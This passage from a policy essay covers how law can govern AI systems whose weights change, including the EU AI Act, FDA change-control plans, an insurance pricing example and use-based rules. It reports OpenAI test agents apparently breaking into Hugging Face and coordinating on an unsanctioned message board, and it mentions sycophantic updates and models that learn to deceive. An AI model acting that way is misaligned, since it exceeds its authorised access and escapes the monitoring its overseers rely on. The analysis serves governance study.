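| Finding | What it means for the other 199 adapters |
|---|---|
| The hand-written limit on premiums works | It also works for every adapter that uses the same limit |
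| One adapter prices fairly | Little, because other insurers' corrections may have taught their adapters something else |
| The base model or shared training code has a fault | All are suspect until the firm has checked them |
| One insurer's corrections have taught its adapter a prejudice | The others need a check for the same prejudice, because other underwriters may share it |

This approach doesn't require anyone to decide in general whether the adapters are one system or 200. The firm would need to record each version's components and training data so that it can find the versions that share a fault.

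### Assistants without a narrow purpose

The Act's test works best for a system with one clear purpose. CERRE points out that general-purpose assistants usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with, because their providers don't sell them for a high-risk use.

If a company builds a tool on top of a general assistant to rank job applicants, the purpose is clear. The tool is high-risk and the company becomes its provider, which creates the missing reference point. But CERRE also describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which HR employees then use to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. It is less clear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers.

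Agents may carry out part of a high-risk task even though nobody chose to use them for it. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines address this by considering linked actions together when they serve a high-risk purpose.

Ferrario proposes that providers describe a general assistant more precisely. The documentation would cover its technical function, such as generating text from prompts, its practical uses, and the social roles it might take on, such as a virtual therapist. It would also list the uses the provider excludes.

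This would help, but providers can abuse a list of exclusions. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, warn that providers may deliberately define the intended purpose narrowly, so that duties pass to whoever uses the system for something else. An exclusion is more convincing if the provider also enforces it and monitors whether customers ignore it. However, the Act doesn't require a system assessment for an assistant that never acquires a high-risk purpose, either initially or after a large change in its behaviour.

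### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Yew and colleagues study what legal scholars call *avoision*, conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In one of their examples, a deployer adapts a high-risk system with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it. The deployer could then argue that it hasn't made a substantial modification, even if fine-tuning would have had the same effect. This could save it considerable money, since some estimates they cite put the cost of bringing an AI system into compliance as high as €400,000.

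The Act's wording gives this argument little support. The definition covers "a change to an AI system", which includes a change to the system prompt. CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidelines should list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including revised system prompts, new tools, different filters and new arrangements for human oversight. If a new prompt makes the insurance tool overcharge some applicants, it affects compliance just as a badly trained adapter would.

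In practice, though, companies do pay attention to the technique they use to adapt a model. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that builds chatbots on GPT-4 and a Swiss firm, Unique AI, that makes agents for banks and insurers. Both use prompts and retrieval rather than retraining the model, and partly for that reason they concluded that they weren't providers of a modified model. Both also exclude high-risk uses, and their reasoning concerned the rules on models, so neither was dodging a new assessment. But a company used to reasoning this way about models could easily apply the same reasoning to a high-risk system, where it would be wrong.

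Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of firms avoiding the Act, which was still new when they wrote, and that courts may reject some of the tactics. They recommend independent assessments because firms that assess themselves can more easily choose a category that suits them. A cheaper safeguard would be to require the same tests before and after every significant change, whatever the technique, so that a firm would gain no legal advantage by choosing prompting over another method.

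### Updates that users don't notice

An update can leave a system compliant and still cause trouble for its users. Suppose an underwriter enters the same applicant's details on Monday and Thursday, and the tool suggests a monthly premium of €40 the first time and €46 the second. Both prices may be within the limits in the firm's assessment, but the underwriter doesn't know whether the tool has learned something useful or picked up a colleague's mistake.

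*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses a problem that Hatherley had named in earlier work. Update opacity occurs when expert users can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. This matters because people learn from experience when to trust a system. After an update, an experienced underwriter may still be relying on what they learned from the previous version.

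The Act's test is too coarse to prevent this, since it covers only changes that affect compliance or purpose, and many smaller changes also affect how people should use a system. Announcing every update wouldn't work either, because an underwriter who received technical notices every morning would soon stop reading them.

Ferrario and Hatherley suggest disclosing a change only when it passes a threshold, and giving different people different information. The insurance firm could keep a fixed set of 1,000 imaginary applicants and price them again after each update. If more than 20 premiums had moved by at least 5 per cent since the last notice, underwriters would get a short message listing the kinds of applicant affected, and compliance staff would get the full results. Measuring from the last notice rather than the last update would also reveal changes that build up over several updates.

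Where continuity matters, the firm could also limit how much each update changes prices, an approach that Ferrario and Hatherley call *update compatibility*. This would make the tool more predictable, but too strict a limit could preserve old errors. If last month's version overcharged people with well-controlled blood pressure, the firm would want the next update to lower their premiums noticeably.

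Their proposal is mainly about the people who use or oversee a system, and they illustrate it with a medical example but don't test it on users. The applicants in the insurance example don't use the tool themselves. An applicant who receives a quote on Thursday can't know that it would have been €6 a month lower on Monday, unless the insurer has a separate duty to tell them.

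## Can a regulator approve in advance how a system will change?

Under the EU AI Act, a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment. The insurance firm could therefore write a *change-control plan* before launch, describing its nightly retraining and the tests each new version must pass, and have the whole procedure assessed once. Medical device regulators have the most experience with such plans, especially the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

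### The FDA's three-part plan

A manufacturer must normally submit a new application to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019, the FDA proposed approving planned changes to AI devices in advance, and Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022. If the FDA approves a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application.

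The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether it will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the new version, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
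- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together.

The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance, which has the same three parts, recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, each tied to its own test. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. It illustrates the limits with imaginary devices:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
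|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still catching emergencies | Claiming to predict emergencies before they begin |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or letting patients use the software themselves |
| Feeding-tube checker for X-rays | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Also looking for collapsed lungs |
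| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the planned change is acceptable, but the manufacturer can't run the test it promised and substitutes another. The FDA would generally treat a device changed in breach of its plan as illegal to sell, and could seize it or go to court. If a new version fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version.

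The intensive-care monitor gains its new ability by accident, during retraining that the plan allows. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can advertise the ability. That is probably enough for a monitor, since it only sounds an alarm. But users of a general chatbot could start using a new ability as soon as they discovered it, even if the company had not advertised it.

To address slow drift, the guidance also says manufacturers should compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version. Many American devices reach the market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to an existing device. Under the 2022 law, if that existing device has a plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, excluding any later changes made under the plan.

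### Devices that learn in use

A plan can cover devices that update automatically, a process the FDA also calls "continuous learning". In principle, a device could adapt continuously, and differently at each hospital. The FDA warns that this adds complexity. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on how far automatic updates can go and discuss them with the agency before applying.

Few manufacturers seem to have gone that far. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for supervising medical AI after its release, reports that manufacturers generally lock a model once the device is on the market, and that even changes within a plan need controlled testing. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan under the current guidance is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". Experience with these plans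 therefore comes mostly from occasional updates that people have tested, and is little help in judging a product that retrains every night.

### How manufacturers have used the plans

Only 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, and American manufacturers made 17.

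Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* reports that the FDA had authorised around 107 devices with plans by mid-2025, but doesn't specify whether all of them used AI. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the number of authorised AI devices at more than 1,247 by then, so fewer than 9 per cent of them can have had a plan. But many of the AI devices reached the market before the 2022 law, so the 2024 figure is a better guide to what manufacturers now choose. The number of AI devices had passed 1,500 by June 2026.

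Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, is a real example of a system updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for *sensitivity* (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and *specificity* (the share without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. Before release, the manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

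The overall targets stay the same across updates, but the check on patient groups compares each version only with the previous one, so small losses could add up. Following the FDA's advice to also compare each version with the original would prevent this.

Outsiders often can't check how well a plan is working. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the required results and how users will learn of an update. Afdideh and colleagues, in their taxonomy of post-training techniques, cite audits of older and current FDA submissions that found missing technical details, including some needed to evaluate changes to a model. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, only 73 reported the sex of the patients in the data, and only 26 reported their race or ethnicity. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but if a summary doesn't mention a group, a doctor can't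 tell whether the original device worked for that group, let alone whether an update made its performance for them worse.

### The EU's version

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the initial conformity assessment. Recital 128 adds that the assessment must have covered the change.

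*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. The insurance firm might write only that it will "retrain each adapter nightly on underwriters' corrections". That describes the method but would permit almost any result, including unfair prices. Because the Act refers to changes in the system "and its performance", the better reading seems to be that the provider must also set limits on how the system's results may change.

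The bigger difference from the American approach is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the insurance firm carries out its own conformity assessment. The firm would write the plan, assess it and then rely on it to avoid another assessment. A regulator might not read the plan until something had gone wrong, so the firm has a reason to keep it vague. The European Commission's forthcoming guidelines on substantial modification could prevent this by requiring numerical limits.

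The Commission could use IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) as a model, which an international group of medical device regulators published that August. It sets out principles for regulators writing their own rules and the key elements of a manufacturer's plan, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### A plan for the insurance tool

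A short plan for the insurance firm might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Nightly training of each insurer's adapter, with the same base model, system prompt, tools and purpose |
| Training data | That insurer's corrections from the past 90 days, with no more than a quarter from any one underwriter |
| Test set | 1,000 past applicants, half of them women, whom the insurer's actuaries have priced independently. The developers never see them or train on them |
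| Accuracy limit | On average, the tool's premiums differ from the actuaries' by no more than 6 per cent |
| Fairness limit | The average overcharge for women and for men differs by no more than 2 percentage points, after allowing for measurement error |
| Gate | Training changes only a copy of the adapter, which replaces the one in service if it meets both limits |
| Rollback | The firm keeps the launch version and the last 30 versions in service, and can restore any of them within an hour |
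| Stopping rule | After five failures in a row, training stops until someone finds the cause |

The gate is similar to the one in Xie's SoftModel, but instead of a single score to beat, it has two separate limits that stay the same from night to night, so higher accuracy can't make up for a loss of fairness.

Suppose the firm trains a new version of one insurer's adapter on Monday night and another on Tuesday night:

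| | Launch version | Monday's version | Tuesday's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the actuaries' premiums | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Average overcharge, women | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Average overcharge, men | 0.1% | 0.1% | −0.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Result | In service at launch | Passes | Fails |

Monday's version goes into service on Tuesday morning. Tuesday's is the most accurate of the three, but it fails because it would overcharge women. Where the actuaries would charge €40 a month, it would charge a woman €41.16 on average and a man €39.92. Monday's version stays in service, so no customer receives a price from Tuesday's.

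The gap is an estimate, because another 1,000 applicants would give a slightly different figure. If individual pricing errors have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the standard error of the gap between 500 women and 500 men is

6 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.38 percentage points

The measured gap is therefore within about 0.7 points of the true gap 95 per cent of the time. The true gap could be 1.2 on Monday and 2.4 on Tuesday, and neither result would change. But a measured gap of 1.8 would fail, because the true gap might be 2.5.

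The plan also needs to specify where training resumes after a failure. If the firm resumed from Tuesday's weights, it would build on whatever caused the overcharging. The firm should go back to Monday's version and leave out Tuesday's corrections until someone has checked them.

Under Article 43(4), Monday's update should need no new assessment, assuming the initial assessment covered the plan. Tuesday's version never reaches the market. But if the firm responded to repeated failures by raising the fairness limit to 4 points, it would be changing the plan itself. The FDA generally expects a new application for such a change, and the EU should treat it as an unplanned change too.

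A fixed test set gradually becomes less useful. After a year, the firm will have tested up to 365 versions of an adapter on the same 1,000 people and kept those that did well, perhaps partly by luck. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. The firm could keep a second set of applicants and use it only once a quarter. It also has to replace old cases as medicine improves and life expectancy changes. When it does, it should also run the launch version on the new cases, so that it can still measure how much the adapter has changed since launch.

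### Checking between updates

A nightly test covers 1,000 known applicants, while the tool prices new ones all day. Incident reports alone won't catch every problem the test misses. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event.

Continuous monitoring is one answer. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, calls it a "compliance fiction" to assume that a system will keep complying after passing one assessment. Her open-source software, GOVLLM, uses AI judges to score a system's answers on each legal requirement as the system produces them. A model that scores below the minimum on any requirement can't receive further requests, even if its combined score is good. When the judges disagree too much, the software refers the matter to a person. New models are tested and need a person's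 approval before entering service, and the software can quarantine them later.

The design suits a system that keeps changing, but the judges aren't yet good enough. Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 cases with known correct answers. The best agreed with those answers 69.1 per cent of the time and the worst 51.5 per cent, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no checklist. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by as much as 25 percentage points. Dussert deliberately chose models that run on a single laptop, so larger ones may do better.

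The insurance firm has an easier job because prices are numbers, so it wouldn't need an AI judge to compare them. It could calculate each week's average premium for women and men with similar health and ask an actuary to investigate when the two averages diverge.

### What a plan needs in order to work

The insurance plan works because the tool has one task, so the firm can list the kinds of applicant it will price and build a test set that represents them. The FDA similarly requires changes to stay within the intended use.

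It also helps that the firm can measure, if only indirectly, whether a price is good. Whether a premium was right depends on when people die, which may take decades to find out. The plan therefore judges prices against the actuaries' prices, so it will reproduce any mistakes they make. Medical devices have a similar problem when the reference standard is a group of doctors' opinions.

Someone must also be able to test each version before it goes into service. The insurance firm can do this because it controls the adapters, the test set and the release. If a firm rented its base model from another company that updated the model without warning, it could follow its plan and still end up running an untested system.

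General-purpose models meet these conditions poorly. People may use the same chatbot for a tax form, a poem and a medical question, and no test set represents everything they ask of it. Many of its answers have no agreed reference to compare them with. The developer can test its own releases, but it can't test every product that other companies build on them or every version that people make from downloaded weights.

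The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices built on generative AI, and it published a discussion paper on them on 18 August (FDA, 2026). According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the risks listed in the discussion paper include unclear limits on a device's intended use and little visibility into the underlying general-purpose model, which usually comes from another company.

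One idea in the paper is a "competency assessment", which Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) describes as loosely modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical work. This may be a sensible way to approve a device with many uses, since examiners don't test doctors on every possible patient either. It is less convincing for later changes. Doctors don't usually forget cardiology when they study dermatology, but retraining can make a model lose earlier abilities, so a device might have to repeat the whole assessment after each update.

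The paper also considers letting developers of general-purpose models submit a file about their models to the FDA, for device makers to rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective. The file would give device makers better information about the model, but they would still need to know when the model changed.

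None of this is official guidance yet. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions on which the FDA wanted comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency had received more than 500 submissions by November.

### Rules on the update process for general-purpose models

A regulator could still require a developer to follow a set procedure whenever it updates a general-purpose model. The developer might have to test for a fixed list of dangers, compare the new version with an older reference version, try it with a small share of users, and keep the old weights. The procedure would also specify who can stop a release and on what grounds.

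OpenAI already did several of these things when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but it released the update even though some expert testers felt that something was off. An approved procedure could have required OpenAI to investigate their concerns before release. That might have prevented the update's sycophancy without anyone having to predict it.

Cursor's process for its coding model is even closer to a change-control plan, because the company tests every new version before releasing it. A regulator could improve on this with little extra work by also asking for a comparison with a fixed older version.

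Such procedures would be harder to run if every user had a personal model. Testing each of 500 million versions on the Canadian researchers' 440 harmful requests would require 220 billion answers every time the models updated. The developer could test a sample instead and, if that revealed too little, limit what any personal version could learn.

The main weakness of an approved update procedure is that it catches only the failures its tests or testers can detect. The FDA can let a manufacturer skip a new review because the tests cover most of what the device does. Tests of a general-purpose model cover only a small part of what it does, and a narrow change can affect behaviour that nobody thought to test, as happened with training on insecure code. A developer that follows an approved procedure should be allowed to release routine updates without asking first, but it should still have to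 reassess the whole model at regular intervals. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for this at least every six months for the most capable models.

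## Does regulating the use avoid the problem of changing weights?

Even with an approved change-control plan, someone has to test every new version of a system. A law could try to avoid this by regulating what people do with AI instead of the AI itself. For the insurance tool, the argument runs as follows:

1. The tool can harm applicants only when an insurer uses it to price their policies.
2. Pricing life insurance remains the same activity however often the firm retrains its adapters.
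3. A rule on pricing therefore applies every day, and nobody has to decide whether today's model is the same as yesterday's.

The argument is fairly convincing for insurers, which regulators can identify and fine, but much less so for agents that choose their own tasks or for weights that anyone can download.

### The case for rules on use

Perault (2025) makes the general case for regulating use in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He argues that governments have usually regulated how people use a technology, not how companies make it. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not restrict how hammers are made. American lawmakers likewise did not regulate the technical protocols behind websites and email, but anyone who used them to break the law was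 still liable.

Perault would start by enforcing existing laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and unfair trade practices, which make no exception for AI. That might mean training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. He would add new laws only where evidence shows a risk and the benefits outweigh the costs. He thinks rules based on a model's mathematics burden start-ups that can't afford dozens of lawyers, and don't change whether a fraudster is liable.

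Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in lighter rules for the companies it funds, and its examples favor its case. Governments regulate how manufacturers make cars, aircraft and medicines, partly because buyers can't check these products for themselves. A hammer also stays the same after someone buys it, unlike a model whose weights keep changing.

A better argument for rules on use is that whether an act is lawful often depends on facts outside the model. The US Federal Trade Commission bans fake product reviews. If someone asks a chatbot for an enthusiastic review of a kettle, the chatbot can't check whether that person owns one. Retraining wouldn't solve this, but a rule on the person who posts the review applies whatever model they used.

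Such rules can also outlast the technology of their day. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare and still governs how AI tools handle patient data. But the weights can still matter, because a model that a hospital fine-tunes on patient records may later reveal some of them, as the models trained on a booking company's messages did. Whoever enforces the law would then need to know what the hospital's current model could reveal.

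### Bans, discrimination law and a change of purpose

A ban on a particular practice is the simplest kind of rule on use. The EU AI Act forbids employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. No test result would make the practice lawful, so nobody has to test each new version. The same is true of the ban on deployers making intimate images without consent. But providers have a corresponding duty, and retraining can put them in breach of it by changing what the system generates.

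Discrimination law sets a standard for a use that is otherwise allowed. Since December 2012, EU law has barred insurers from charging women and men different premiums because of their sex. The rule applies whether an underwriter, a spreadsheet or an adapter chose the price. If a night's training teaches the tool to overcharge women, the insurer can't defend itself by pointing out that the previous version was fair. (A harder case is an adapter that never sees an applicant's sex but picks it up from their occupation or medical history.)

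Under Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, a change of use can also turn a deployer into a provider. Suppose an insurer gives its staff a general writing assistant that isn't sold for high-risk work, and its underwriters begin pasting in health questionnaires and asking what premium to charge. If this changes the assistant's intended purpose, the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the weights haven't changed. The EU has postponed this provision, along with others, to 2 December 2027.

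The advantage of this trigger is that the insurer can see what its underwriters are doing without knowing anything about the model. The duties that follow are harder to meet, because they concern the system itself. The insurer would need evidence about the accuracy and robustness of a model that another company trained and may update without warning.

Article 25(2) normally obliges the original provider to give the new provider information and technical access. That obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An insurer could therefore take on all the duties of a provider without the documents it needs to fulfil them. It would be sensible for the insurer to stop using the system for pricing and buy a tool made for that purpose.

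### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado recently moved from regulating systems to regulating use. Its 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems but never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

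In May, a legal challenge by xAI still threatened to delay the law. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) continued to give 1 January as the starting date.

The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by then. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) gives the response of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to a draft of 6 October. The draft kept the January date, though the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months from publication of the final rules, since a promise of lenient enforcement isn't binding.

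The law applies when a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about, for example, a job, home, loan or insurance, and affects the outcome. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider the decision. These duties apply whether or not the weights have changed.

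California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day but cover less. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only if a business uses a system's output without real human involvement, and that they don't list insurance among the areas they cover. An insurance pricing tool that leaves the final decision to an underwriter would fall outside them for both reasons.

Colorado's law regulates use, but it also requires developers to keep track of changing weights. Developers must tell deployers about every "material update", which expressly includes a change to the model's parameters if the developer should know that the change is likely to affect the tool's results in a way that matters for its intended use. Developers must also keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, and someone who receives an adverse decision can ask which version the deployer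 used. The legislators could hardly have left out such requirements, because a company can't explain a decision properly without knowing what produced it.

The new law treats most insurers as complying in their insurance business because they are subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurers' algorithms. The exemption names only insurers and their affiliates, so the firm that makes the pricing tool would probably still have a developer's duties if it sold the tool in Colorado.

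The firm would have to decide which of its nightly updates are material. The statute doesn't specify which earlier version to compare an update with. As with notices to underwriters, the safest choice is the version in use when the firm last notified the insurer.

Keeping the old weights would also help, though the statute doesn't expressly require it. Otherwise an applicant might learn the version number of an adapter that no longer exists, and nobody could rerun the quote. An adapter with 0.4 per cent of 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 0.56 gigabytes. Three years of nightly versions for all 200 insurers would come to about 123 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard disks.

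### Evidence about today's version

How much a regulator needs to know about the current weights depends on what the rule requires of the user:

| Rule on use | What a regulator has to establish | Does it need evidence about the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring employees' emotions | The employer used AI for this | Very little |
| Colorado's notice before a decision | The deployer gave the notice | No |
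| Colorado's explanation after an adverse decision | The deployer described the tool's role correctly | Yes, for the version that produced the output |
| EU ban on different premiums for women and men | The insurer's prices differ because of sex | Yes, or evidence from the prices it charged |

The last row shows where a rule on use has a real advantage. Suppose one insurer prices 40 people a day, half of them women, and an actuary later calculates what each should have paid. If individual pricing errors have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, as in the change-control plan, the standard error of one day's gap between women and men is

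6 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

A true gap of 3 points could easily go unnoticed that day, and by the next morning the firm has replaced the adapter. Over 60 working days the insurer prices 2,400 people, and the standard error falls to about 0.24 points, so a 3-point gap would be obvious. The regulator doesn't have to know which of the 60 or more versions caused it, because the insurer is responsible for all its prices.

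By then, hundreds of women have paid too much. To prevent the harm, the firm would have had to test the model before each release, as in the change-control plan. To correct the problem, the firm also has to find out which night's training introduced it. So a rule on use lets a court avoid deciding whether the model is the same, but an insurer that wants to comply still has to ask whether yesterday's test results hold today.

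Applicants can't easily start an investigation because each sees only their own price. A regulator would have to collect prices routinely instead of waiting for complaints.

### Agents without a single use

The firm built the insurance tool for one use, but an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools, may have many. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut staffing costs by 5 per cent. The agent might rearrange shifts, which Colorado's law exempts as routine scheduling. It might also rank employees for dismissal, which the law would cover if managers relied on the ranking. The company may not notice when the agent moves from an exempt task to a regulated one.

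That is a problem for any duty that must be met before the use. The company can't warn employees that AI will influence a decision about their jobs if it only finds out afterwards. It could limit the agent's tools and permissions in advance, but that means controlling the system as well as its use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators face the same difficulty on a larger scale. To regulate the uses of advanced AI, legislators would have to foresee the main risks of each use, including scientific and commercial activities that don't exist yet. A rule that assumes current methods could also accidentally prohibit better ones.

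Rules on use are also not always lighter than rules on models. A Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan interpret its definition of a decision as so broad that a business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the network's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They worry that the paperwork would have discouraged ordinary companies from adopting AI.

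Colorado avoided the worst of this by excluding advertising, drafting help and trivial uses. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the draft rules defining material influence went further than the statute, but a law can still be narrower than the Texas bill. The paper also leaves aside specialised systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and concedes that impact assessments might be reasonable where a bank or insurer lets AI make decisions.

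An opinion essay in Fortune (2026) proposes treating agents more like drivers or doctors. It argues that regulators should evaluate agents continuously in real use, because tests before release can't cover tools that nobody has invented yet. This suits open-ended work better than a list of approved uses. But it doesn't avoid the problem of changing weights, because an agent's abilities can change overnight if its provider replaces the model, while a driver's abilities rarely change that quickly.

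Users may never see some risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan are most concerned about models that learn during training to deceive people or pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A user is unlikely to detect this and may be the victim. For example, a rule requiring a company to use an AI agent responsibly does little to protect the company if the agent defrauds it.

### Users who can't pay and weights that nobody can recall

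Rules on use also depend on regulators being able to find the user, and on the user having something to lose. Insurers hold licences, keep records and have money to compensate customers, but an anonymous fraudster in another country may be impossible to find and have little to lose. If someone with €50,000 in savings causes €500 million of damage, the victims can recover at most 0.01% of their losses from that person. The threat of prison may deter some people, but not those who expect to avoid it or don't care.

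Giving investigators more money, as Perault suggests, would help with fraud and other common crimes, because catching some offenders discourages others. It would help less with an attack that kills many people, because punishment would come too late.

Open-weight models make this problem harder because the developer can't withdraw every copy after release, see what people do with the model or make sure that its safeguards stay in place. It can publish a safer version, but it can't do what OpenAI did with GPT-4o and switch everyone back to an earlier one.

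Security updates have long been a partial answer for software. When someone reports a flaw in Drupal, a free program for building websites, its security team prepares a fix and tells site owners to upgrade. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on open-weight AI by Drupal's founder, describes this process (Buytaert, 2026). This process works because most site owners want the fix. An insurer using a faulty base model would want one too, but someone who downloaded a model to write malicious software would probably prefer the version with weaker safeguards.

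### Harm before any customer uses the model

The argument for regulating use also assumes that harm begins with a user. In July 2026, OpenAI was putting AI agents through a cybersecurity evaluation, with no customer directing them, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

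Defenders of use-based rules can reply that OpenAI was itself using the agents when it tested them. That is a fair reading of "use", but it removes most of the practical difference between regulating use and regulating development. A rule on this use would have to cover how a developer isolates and monitors its experiments, which is the kind of rule that advocates of use-based regulation want to avoid.

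They can also point to existing law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November without relying on an AI-specific statute. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

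California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, along with penalties and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI says that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

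The lawsuit supports Perault's claim that general laws already cover much. It doesn't support leaving development alone, because California objects to the development. The lawsuit also has weaknesses as a substitute for rules on testing. It came four months after the attack, and until a court rules, other developers won't know how much isolation is enough. Part of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety, so a company that promised less might be less exposed to that part.

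The penalties are also hard to predict, because each defendant would owe $2,500 per violation and a court could count violations in different ways. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted the people the company misled, the total could be far higher. The court order probably matters more than the penalty under either count.

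A developer can also face liability after customers have used its model. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit refers to the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims.

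Changing weights complicate such cases because a court asking whether a model's answers were defective needs to know which version gave them, and a product name like GPT-4o may cover several versions. Records like those Colorado requires would therefore also be useful in cases brought under other laws.

### Duties at each point of control

Buytaert's proposal keeps rules on use but adds duties for other people who could prevent the harm. He compares it to road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers take a test, and bars can lose their licences. For AI, he would divide the duties like this:

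| Who | What they control | Their responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and release | Testing, and deciding whether to release |
| Website that distributes weights | What it hosts | Showing where files came from and checking that they are intact |
| Product builder | Tools, data and permissions | Limiting what the system can do and when a person must approve it |
| User | The request | Avoiding deliberate misuse |

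This answers several of the objections to regulating use alone. For instance, a company that lets an agent propose changes to employees' contracts could block the agent from making those changes without approval. That limit would still work after the provider updated the model, as long as the agent couldn't get around it.

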